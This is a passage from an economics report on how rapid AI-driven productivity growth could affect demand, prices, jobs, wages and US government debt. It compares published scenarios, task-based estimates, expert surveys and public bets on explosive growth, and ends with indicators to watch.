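| Output 200, wages 120 | 160 | 40 (20%) |
| Output 200, wages 60 | 130 | 70 (35%) |
| Output 200, wages 30 | 115 | 85 (43%) |
| Output 200, wages 30, and the government moves 90 from owners to workers | 160 | 40 (20%) |

If wages fall by half, investment has to more than quadruple to make up for lost household spending. Rapid growth would itself require a very high rate of investment. With $3 of capital for each $1 of output, growth of 12 percent requires investing 51 percent of output. Building data centres, power stations and robots could absorb everything that households did not buy, as long as the owners expected to find customers for what these would eventually produce. If owners lost that confidence, they would stop building, and incomes would fall further. A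 central bank could cut interest rates to encourage them to invest, but not far below zero.

Transfers could replace the lost wages directly, as in the last row. The right amount would depend on how much firms were investing. Transfers that were too small during a slump would leave machines idle, while large transfers during an investment boom would push up prices because households and builders would compete for the same goods.

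Demand is not lacking at the moment. Furman describes an American economy in which inflation is above the Federal Reserve's target and AI is adding to demand. But about half of the demand AI adds comes from the rise in share prices, so a fall in the stock market could remove that half.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, because output would rise greatly while labour's share of it fell sharply. If output rose tenfold and wages went from 60 to 6 percent of it, total pay would stay the same. In the three-year example, people move into the slow half and real wages rise 2.3-fold over ten years, so they can afford the extra output. A lack of buyers is therefore mainly a problem for an economy that needs little human work, but it could appear much sooner if people who lost their jobs in the fast half could not find others in the slow half.

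## What such a rate would do to prices, jobs and public finances

In the three-year example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, average pay more than doubles in ten years and about a quarter of all workers move to a different kind of work. The table applies the two-sector formula at three dates. Prices and pay are measured relative to the average price of everything people buy, which removes general inflation.

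| | Start | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in the fast half | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10.1 |
| Price of a fast-half product | 100 | 69 | 44 | 23 |
| Price of a slow-half product | 100 | 137 | 178 | 231 |
| Pay per hour | 100 | 137 | 178 | 231 |
| Fast half's share of workers | 50% | 41% | 33% | 24% |

### Household bills

The price of fast-half products halves every three years relative to slow-half products. If the central bank keeps average inflation at 2 percent, fast-half prices fall by about 10 percent a year in the first three years, while slow-half prices rise by 13 percent a year. Many households would probably complain about inflation, although their pay would also be rising by 13 percent a year.

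Most bills pay for a mixture of the two. Suppose that fast-half work accounts for the whole cost of software, 80 percent of the cost of routine legal work such as a will, 30 percent of a medical bill and 10 percent of housing costs. (These shares are invented.)

| Bill that is $1,000 today | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Working time needed to pay it in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $686 | $444 | $230 | 10% of today's |
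| Legal | $824 | $711 | $646 | 28% |
| Medical | $1,167 | $1,378 | $1,688 | 73% |
| Housing | $1,304 | $1,644 | $2,105 | 91% |

The legal bill stops falling at about $640 in year 12 and then rises slowly. By then, four-fifths of the bill pays for the fifth of the work that never got faster. The housing figure is probably too low because the example leaves out land, and richer households would bid up the price of land in good locations.

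Someone whose wages rise with the average would find all four bills easier to pay. A retiree whose pension rises only with average prices would face a medical bill 69 percent higher, with no raise to cover it.

### A quarter of the workforce changes sector

In the United States, the 26-point fall in the fast half's share of workers would mean roughly 42 million moves in ten years.

Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do today. Farming's share of workers fell by about 3 percentage points a decade, compared with 26 in the example. Manufacturing's share of jobs outside farming has shrunk at a similar pace, from about 30 percent in the 1950s to 8 percent now. American factories came closer to the example in their worst decade, between 2000 and 2010, when they cut about a third of their jobs. Some of the towns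 that lost those jobs have never recovered. The fast half would cut a third of its jobs in six years, and it starts with half of all workers.

If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of the fast half's workers retire each year. If employers never replaced them, retirement alone would bring the fast half's share of employment down to 39 percent after ten years. The remaining 15 points of the decline, or about 24 million people, would have to move out of the fast half in mid-career.

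Such moves often go badly for the people who make them, although the example assumes that they all immediately earn the going wage. Telephone companies took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate their switchboards. Imas told Patel that the operators mostly found other work, but at lower pay and often for fewer hours than they wanted.

It may also understate how many people have to move. The formula shifts spending only when relative prices change, but people also want different things as they get richer. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors, and prices only about a quarter. The fast half will shrink below 24 percent if richer households mainly want more care, teaching and restaurant meals, but it will shrink less if they want more software and financial advice.

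### When cheaper output creates jobs

Suppose lawyers write each contract in half the time and charge half the price. If clients buy 1.5 times as many contracts, a quarter of the jobs disappear. If they buy 2.5 times as many, the number of jobs grows by a quarter.

Cotton weaving is the standard example of job growth despite automation. James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because people who had owned very few clothes bought cheap cloth in enormous quantities. Textile employment fell in the twentieth century, when most customers already had plenty. Software may still be at the stage where demand grows quickly, since many firms would like more of it than they can afford. But as Patel pointed out, companies can lay off programmers well before anyone finds uses for the extra code.

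Employment could in principle grow across the whole fast half too. At an elasticity of 2, its share of workers rises to 67 percent after three years, 80 percent after six and 91 percent after ten. Office workers would be spared, but the labour market as a whole would not. After ten years, 41 percent of all workers would have had to leave the slow half, and its output would have fallen to 18 percent of its starting level. It is hard to believe that people twice as rich, let alone five times, would accept less than a fifth as much nursing and building, so growing employment is a much better forecast for particular products than for half of the economy.

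### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published attempt to follow such changes through the labour market. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published it in September as a working paper, but the views are the authors' own. This report has already mentioned earlier work on growth by two of them, the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones. The paper presents three scenarios for the years to 2030 and does not assign probabilities to them.

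In the model, people or machines carry out many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the three-year example. The model divides workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent of workers. Each scenario sets how much of the economy's work AI can do, how often firms use it for that work, how much it raises productivity, how much of its use replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear.

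In the middle scenario, AI can do 30 percent of all work by 2030 and firms use it for 40 percent of that, so it is involved in 12 percent of the total. Productivity in that work rises by 57 percent, or 0.45 in natural logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of national income, so by Hulten's rule TFP rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, because firms also add machines. Who gets the gain depends on how readily investors supply those machines. If they supplied any amount at the old rate of return, the average wage would rise by about 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors want a higher return, which leaves about 2 percent for wages.

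Unemployment comes from two delays. Pay for cognitive work takes a year to move halfway to the level at which everyone could find work, and firms lay people off in the meantime. These workers then have trouble changing occupation. In normal times, an hour spent looking for a job in the other occupational group is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. This falls to 8 percent in the middle scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

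| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use it | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity in that work | – | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| AI use that replaces people | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
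| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The starting values come from data, including records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, Census figures on business use of AI and trials of AI at work. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and a reader might worry that the publisher's interests influenced them. However, all the equations are public, and anyone can enter other values in an online version. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP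 8.6 percent higher, but opinions varied widely. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

The model assumes that AI is involved in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. To reach the 2030 values, this share would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 in the substantial one and every nine or ten in the extreme one. The starting share may be too low. In the survey that Nordqvist reported, workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of all working hours in May 2026, which is already above the modest scenario's 4 percent for 2030. Workers may have counted hours in which AI did only part of the work, but even half that figure would make the modest scenario's 2030 value look too low.

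The extreme scenario has a different weakness, which is the amount of investment it requires. Its capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The model has about $3.50 of capital for each $1 of yearly output, so the extra machines and buildings are worth about two years of American GDP. Building them in the three and a half years available would take roughly half of each year's output on top of ordinary investment, unless foreign investors paid for much of it.

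In the extreme scenario modelled by Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 10 percent higher. When they make capital harder to supply, with a third of the baseline elasticity, GDP is 21 percent higher and the average wage is 9 percent lower. Even this version needs extra capital worth more than a year's output, so its wage figure deserves at least as much attention as the main result. With unlimited capital at the old return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher.

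Their other check varies how fast pay adjusts in the extreme scenario, and cognitive workers lose heavily at either speed. If cognitive pay adjusts at once, it falls 42 percent below its no-AI path and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If the adjustment has a half-life of seven years, cognitive pay ends up 3 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

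The model leaves out robots, slumps in demand and most of the feedback from AI research to better AI. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound.

### The same growth with different pay

The extreme scenario and the three-year example produce almost the same rise in GDP over three and a half years.

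| | Three-year example | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in GDP over 3.5 years | 44% | 40% |
| Growth in the last of those years | 10%, slowing | 15%, speeding up |
| Rise in average pay | 44% | About 16% |
| Workers who have left the affected work | 10% of all workers | 13% of all workers |
| Unemployment | None, by assumption | 11.9% |

Pay differs so much because the example has no capital, so all output goes to wages. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81 percent higher and they receive nearly all of the increase in GDP. People who agree on how fast productivity will grow could therefore still disagree about whether most workers will be better off.

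Amodei has forecast fast growth together with high unemployment. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He imagined an economy that grows by 10 percent a year and balances its budget while a fifth of people have no work. The extreme scenario shows that fast growth and high unemployment can occur together if machines take over work faster than people can change occupations. But unemployment reaches 12 percent only with the most aggressive settings, and reaching 20 percent would take something more, such as robots that also displaced manual workers.

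The government could afford to compensate cognitive workers in that scenario. Korinek and colleagues calculate that paying them about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would keep their total income at the level it would have reached without AI. They add that past losers from economic change, such as the regions that competed with Chinese imports, mostly received no compensation.

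Compensating workers would be much less affordable if AI replaced many people without being much cheaper than they were. The researcher Molly Kinder calls this case the "messy middle". When Patel asked about it, Trammell said that it was possible but required a narrow range of conditions. Korinek and colleagues give an example that combines the substantial scenario's pace of AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and scarce capital. GDP is then 7 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. Each setting is within the range they consider elsewhere in the paper, so the conditions may be less narrow than Trammell suggests.

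### What stays scarce

In the long run, wages depend on whether people still want things that only other people can provide. Trammell pointed out that no product is fully automated today. Even in American electronics, about half the value goes to workers once suppliers are included. He and Imas expect some products to eventually need no human work at any stage.

Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. This includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. In one of his experiments, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made one. He also cites Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas claims only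 that labour's share of income won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

Trammell's own central prediction is less favourable to workers. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting what people will buy once machines make everything cheap. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, this person might expect people to soon have enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other products, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. If AI keeps inventing products that machines can make alone, people may never have enough of them, and money spent on them would pay no wages.

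Trammell's example of singers suits his argument, but spending on teachers and doctors has grown enormously. However, those jobs survived partly because no machine could do them. Customers have rarely had to decide how much extra they would pay for a human doctor when a machine was just as good, and an auction of art prints is weak evidence of what they would choose. Imas himself complains that economists lack the data.

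Land will stay scarce, and computing may stay scarce for years. Patel noted in June 2026 that renting an H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable. While computing is scarce, much of the gain from AI goes to whoever owns the chips.

### Would growth make government debt manageable?

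Kling's *Kurzweilomics* (2005) applied Kurzweil's forecast to public finances. If growth kept accelerating, Kling wrote, the mountain of debt that Americans feared would "seem like a molehill by 2040", and the country would easily pay it off. He was still uneasy about the government promising so much to future retirees. Federal debt held by the public was about 36 percent of GDP in 2005. It is now about 100 percent, and the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects 120 percent in 2036.

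According to Fortune, Musk said in February 2026 that the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, and that nothing else could solve the debt problem.

The arithmetic needs three numbers. If *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* the growth of GDP in dollars and *p* the primary deficit (the deficit before interest) as a share of GDP, then

next year's debt ratio = this year's × (1 + *i*)/(1 + *g*) + *p*

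The table starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP and assumes the economy grows as in the three-year example, with 2 percent inflation. The first column of results uses a primary deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP, the average in CBO's projections. The second adds 1.8 percentage points to that deficit for lost tax revenue, as explained below.

| Average interest rate | Debt after 10 years, primary deficit 2.1% | Debt after 10 years, primary deficit 3.9% |
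|---|---|---|
| 3.4%, as in 2025 | 66% of GDP | 80% |
| 5.2% | 76% | 92% |
| 8% | 96% | 113% |
| Always equal to growth | 121% | 139% |

Kling and Musk are right if interest rates stay where they are, because the debt ratio then falls by a third even though the government keeps borrowing. But if the interest rate matches growth, the ratio ends up almost exactly where CBO expects it to be without a boom.

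Interest rates would probably rise, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, while firms want to borrow more to build. The 5.2 percent row adds the 1.8-point rise in the return to capital from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues say that a planned improvement to the model could make that rise much larger. The government would have some protection from higher rates at first, because it pays them only as old bonds mature.

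The tax base is the other weak point. Individual income taxes bring in 52 percent of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6 percent, according to Fortune (2026), and most of the rest comes from payroll taxes on wages. Suppose the government collects 22 percent of labour income and 10 percent of capital income (invented but reasonable rates). If labour's share of GDP falls from 60 percent to 45.2 percent, as in the extreme scenario, revenue falls from 17.2 to 15.4 percent of GDP, the 1.8-point drop shown in the table. Total revenue still rises because GDP is 32 percent higher, but by only 19 percent. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* says Yale's Budget Lab reached a similar conclusion with its own model, finding that the revenue gain by 2030 could be about half as large if AI replaces workers. Congress could tax capital more heavily, so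 the constraint is partly political.

AI-driven growth could make American debt more sustainable, partly because the tax system is progressive, according to a study by Kung and colleagues summarised by KfW (2026), the German development bank. Tax brackets rise with inflation but not with real wages, so if real pay more than doubled, many people would move into higher brackets. This would help public finances most if the gains went to wages.

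Spending matters even more than revenue. The government spends about 20 percent of GDP before interest. If that spending grew by only 1.8 percent a year in real terms while GDP rose 2.3-fold, it would fall to about 10 percent of GDP, and the budget would run a large surplus. Kling's analogy of a lottery winner paying off a loan depends on similar restraint, since the winner must not spend the money on a bigger car.

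Governments would find this harder because many of their costs rise with wages. Social Security benefits for new retirees do (Cato Institute, 2026), and so does the pay of teachers, nurses and soldiers, who work mostly in the half of the economy where productivity grows slowly but pay has to keep up with the rest. In a growth and budget model described in the Washington Examiner, higher interest and health-care costs more than cancel the extra tax revenue, and the deficit keeps growing. That result is at the pessimistic end, and it assumes that health care stays inefficient. If AI made hospitals cheaper to run, health-care costs would offset less of the extra revenue.

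Most published estimates assume a much smaller boom than the three-year example and find that it would improve public finances but not fully repair them. In the Budget Lab's case of faster productivity growth with full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2, and debt stays at about 100 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). A study published by Brookings finds that an exceptional productivity boom could cut annual deficits from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, but that more than half of this gain could disappear if AI shifts income to capital, raises interest rates, puts people out of work, lengthens retirements and starts an arms race.

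Musk's prediction of significant deflation weakens his own case, because debts are fixed in dollars and falling prices make them harder to repay. If average prices fell by 5 percent a year and the government still paid 3.4 percent interest, debt in the three-year example would reach 123 percent of GDP after ten years instead of 66 percent. The prediction is doubtful, though. Musk argued that the money supply can't grow as fast as output, but the Federal Reserve can create money as fast as it likes. Cheaper software and legal work also need not lower the average price level when haircuts, nursing and rent are going up.

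## Putting odds on the forecast and choosing what to watch

How much a household or a finance ministry should prepare for such changes depends on how likely they are. Researchers have tried to estimate the odds by adding up the tasks AI could do, surveying experts and looking at history, and a few people have bet their own money. Their probabilities for very fast growth range from about 1 to 25 percent, partly because they disagree and partly because each probability refers to a different event.

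### Adding up the tasks

Two well-known papers from 2024, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth*, use the same formula to estimate how much AI will raise TFP over ten years:

TFP gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs in those tasks

Exposure here means only that AI could do the task. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers' inputs.

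| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 0.68 points a year. Each of their inputs is higher than Acemoglu's by at most a factor of three, but because the inputs multiply, their result is about ten times as high.

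Estimates of exposure to AI depend heavily on how much of a task AI must be able to do for the task to count. Acemoglu counts only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon starts from the same classification of tasks but also counts those of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. He gets 40 percent of GDP instead of 20.

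Acemoglu and Arnon both take the 23 percent from a study of when computer vision would be cheaper than having workers do visual tasks. The figure was a reasonable stopgap in 2024, but it is probably the most outdated of the four inputs, because it describes a different kind of AI at the prices of the time, and the price of a given AI capability has since been falling about 13-fold a year.

Arnon adds a timetable by multiplying the long-run gain by the share of eventual users who have adopted AI so far. Growth therefore rises while adoption spreads and falls back once it is complete. Arnon projects that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032, and that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. After that, AI adds only about 0.04 points a year, because the sectors that use it most were already growing faster than the rest and now make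 up more of the economy.

This formula cannot produce repeated doublings, whatever the inputs. Suppose AI could do every task at no cost, and every task were worth automating. With labour at 57 percent of costs, the cost of producing everything would fall by 57 percent, and TFP would rise to 1/(1 − 0.57), or 2.3 times its old level. That is a little more than one doubling, and it can happen only once. The forecast depends on further improvement in the machines, new products and faster research, which the formula leaves out.

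The three-year example follows the same pattern in the formula if half of output is exposed, all of that half is worth automating, and labour is the only cost. One doubling of productivity in the exposed half cuts its costs by 50 percent, so total costs fall by a quarter and the economy becomes 1.33 times as productive. It is 1.6 times as productive after two doublings and 1.78 times after three, and it never gets past 2. These results assume an elasticity of substitution near zero, because the formula keeps the basket of goods fixed even though people would switch to goods that had become cheaper.

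Low task-based estimates are therefore weak evidence against the forecast. They are better evidence of how much today's tools could add if they stopped improving, which is modest even on generous assumptions. If 60 percent of GDP is exposed, 80 percent of that is worth automating and the saving is 60 percent, the formula gives a gain of 16 percent over ten years, or about 1.5 points a year. The gain in the example is about 12 points in the first year.

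### The spread of published forecasts

Cunningham has collected 14 forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to the 30 percent growth in the GATE model. The median is about 0.7 points, using the midpoint of each forecast's range.

Twelve of the 14 are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. Both high figures come from models in which machines can eventually do every task. The 18 percent figure comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years and wages fall by about 85 percent. If full automation takes only five years, output in their model doubles every four years.

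The share of these forecasts that predict fast growth, two in 14, is not a sound estimate of its probability. At least five of the 14, including Arnon's, use Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, so they leave out whatever it leaves out. Another, from the Bank for International Settlements, takes its assumed productivity gain from two of the others. The forecasts also measure different things, including European TFP, American output per hour and world output.

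### Asking experts

The most careful survey so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to a summary of the same name by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the project.

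Each person read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030 and estimated how likely each description was to fit best. A task counted as something AI could do only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone was using AI for it.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
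| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk; compress years of research into months or days; work in any home or factory | 14% |

AI specialists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62 percent, and economists gave them 61 percent. Every group's median forecast was for American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, about half a point above the usual official projections.

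Karger and colleagues also asked people to suppose that the rapid scenario had come true. In that case, the economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force was a fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, and they attributed about half of that fall to AI.

These answers imply small odds of GDP growth above 7 percent. If a tenth of the probability lies above the top of the range, the chance of rapid progress followed by growth that fast is 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent. These economists' overall odds should be somewhat higher, because AI could also reach the rapid scenario's abilities after 2030.

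But 7 percent GDP growth is a different event from the one in the forecast. If the fast half doubled in productivity every three years from 2026 to 2050, total output per hour would rise 3.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. That is an average of 5.4 percent a year, which is inside the economists' range. At an elasticity near zero, the average would be 2.9 percent, below their median for the rapid scenario. An economist could therefore give the typical answers to this survey and still believe that half of the economy will improve as fast as computers did. The answers clearly conflict with the forecast only at an elasticity of one, where the average is 12.2 percent.

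A survey like this is most useful for showing where people disagree. Cunningham argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the long-run forecasts and found that more of it came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and that arguing more about AI itself does little to bring them closer to agreement.

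Surveys are much worse at showing who is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting growth after machines outperform people at most work. The economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of chips and power, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. These are good reasons, but every respondent had read the same history, so 69 similar answers are weaker evidence than 69 independent ones. As far as anyone has measured, opinion has not moved much since. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a later result from the Institute, in which roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

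### The argument from precedent

People who expect explosive growth often point out that world growth has already risen about tenfold, from perhaps 0.3 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 3 percent, and that another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's 2021 report, objected that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows. If growth in the distant past was 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. We know the increase in percentage points much more reliably. It was about three, and growth has never risen by the 27 points needed to reach 30 percent.

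Jones also calculated that at 30 percent annual growth, income would double about every two and a half years, making people roughly 1,000 times as rich after 25 years. The average American today lives on about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so all of human progress so far would have to happen again ten times over within a generation. Each round would make existing machines, skills and companies worthless, and their owners would lobby to stop it.

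Davidson replied with an imaginary debate set in 1600. One economist says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and might rise tenfold again. Another answers that history supports an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, and that growth of 3 percent would mean centuries of invention in a decade. The second sounds more careful but turns out to be wrong. Davidson accepted that this doesn't make 30 percent growth likely, but argued that its strangeness isn't enough to rule it out.

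He also thought that a large rise in income would need fewer new inventions than Jones supposed. Some people already consume $1 million of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase, or 18 years of 30 percent annual growth. However, part of what the rich buy is other people's time and the best locations, and not everyone can have a personal chef or a house on the same beach. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview that Grilo (2026) shared on a forum, goes further and argues that an automated economy could double every year even under heavy regulation. It uses the fastest-reproducing organisms as evidence of how quickly physical things can copy themselves.

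Most of this dispute concerns 30 percent growth across the whole economy, but the three-year example requires much less growth. Its first-year growth of 12 percent has precedents in East Asia, although those countries were catching up by adopting existing technology. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if its effect matched that of electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 points if it matched that of computing in 1990s America. The forecast requires AI to add about ten times as much as either.

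### What people have bet

In August 2026 five people agreed on terms for a bet on explosive growth in the United States. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bet uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data and counts only humans as people.

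The wager is three separate bets, each at four to one. William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Benjamin Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. All amounts rise with consumer prices. If no quarter qualifies, the bets settle in early 2034. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, sides with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives different stakes and also names Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson, who may have joined later.

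At four to one, a bettor on fast growth breaks even if its chance is 20 percent. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, so 20 percent lies between their estimates and is neither man's own. Money is also worth less to people who have become much richer. Since MacAskill would win only in a booming economy, he should want a chance well above 20 percent before accepting. Moll would lose only in that same economy, when he could best afford it.

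Moll could win this bet even if the forecast about half of output came true. In the three-year example, total output grows by 11.5 to 13 percent in the first year. Annual growth passes 15 percent only if the elasticity is well above one; at an elasticity of 2, that happens in the third year.

Two older bets have the same odds but a higher threshold. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes how Matthew Barnett bet $1,000 against Ted Sanders's $4,000 that, before 2043, either world output or world energy use would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. Barnett and Sanders denominated their bet in shares of a stock-market fund so that the winnings would keep some of their value in a boom. Barnett then made a similar bet with the economist Bryan Caplan.

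| Whose odds | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Rapid AI progress by 2030, then growth above 7% | About 1.4%, by the calculation above |
| MacAskill and Moll | 15% growth in American GDP per person within a year, by the end of 2033 | 20% to break even |
| Barnett and Sanders | 30% growth in world output or energy use within a year, before 2043 | 20% to break even |
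| Paul Christiano | Four years in a row of growth above 10%, before 2045 | 25% |

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested the last figure while negotiating a possible bet with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. At an elasticity of 0.5, the three-year example would also narrowly fail this test, because growth drops below 10 percent in the fourth year.

The bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon concerns a much smaller acceleration. Brynjolfsson wins if American output per hour grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent so far, so he needs only about 0.8 percent a year from now on. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* expects him to win, but quotes the economist Daniel Rock's view that any AI in today's statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, with generative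 AI still too new to show up. At 1.8 percent a year, output per hour takes 39 years to double, so a win for Brynjolfsson would provide almost no evidence about a doubling every three years.

### Thresholds for changing one's mind

How much new evidence should change these probabilities depends on how often it would appear if the forecast were wrong. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. An indicator then passes a threshold that it would pass 80 percent of the time if the forecast were right and 10 percent of the time if the forecast were wrong. The odds rise eightfold, to 8 to 19, or about 30 percent. If the indicator would pass the threshold 40 percent of the time with the forecast wrong, instead of 10 percent, the probability would rise only to about 10 percent.

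The thresholds below lie about halfway between normal conditions and the three-year example with an elasticity of 0.5. Two years in a row above a threshold would be much stronger evidence than one.

| Indicator | In the example | Threshold | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of exposed services, relative to other services | Fall 21% a year | Fall 10% a year | Falling wages, or AI sold at a loss |
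| Output per hour in the fast half's industries | Up 26% a year | Up 14% a year | Layoffs after overhiring |
| Total investment | About 34% of GDP | 27% of GDP | Data centres displacing other building |
| Real interest rate over ten years | About 9% | 6% | Government borrowing, or fear of AI |
| National output per hour | Up 12% a year | Up 7% a year | One strong quarter |

The indicators appear in roughly the order they should move. Investment and interest rates could move earlier, because both respond to what people expect.

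Prices are the first thing to watch because statisticians publish them monthly and competition forces firms to pass on their savings. The services to track are those customers already buy in standard units, such as tax returns, wills, insurance administration and bookkeeping. A collapse in one small trade would prove little. Copywriters, for example, make up about 0.17 percent of the American workforce, according to AI Frontiers, which also proposes watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' holds up, AI is probably automating only the easy tasks.

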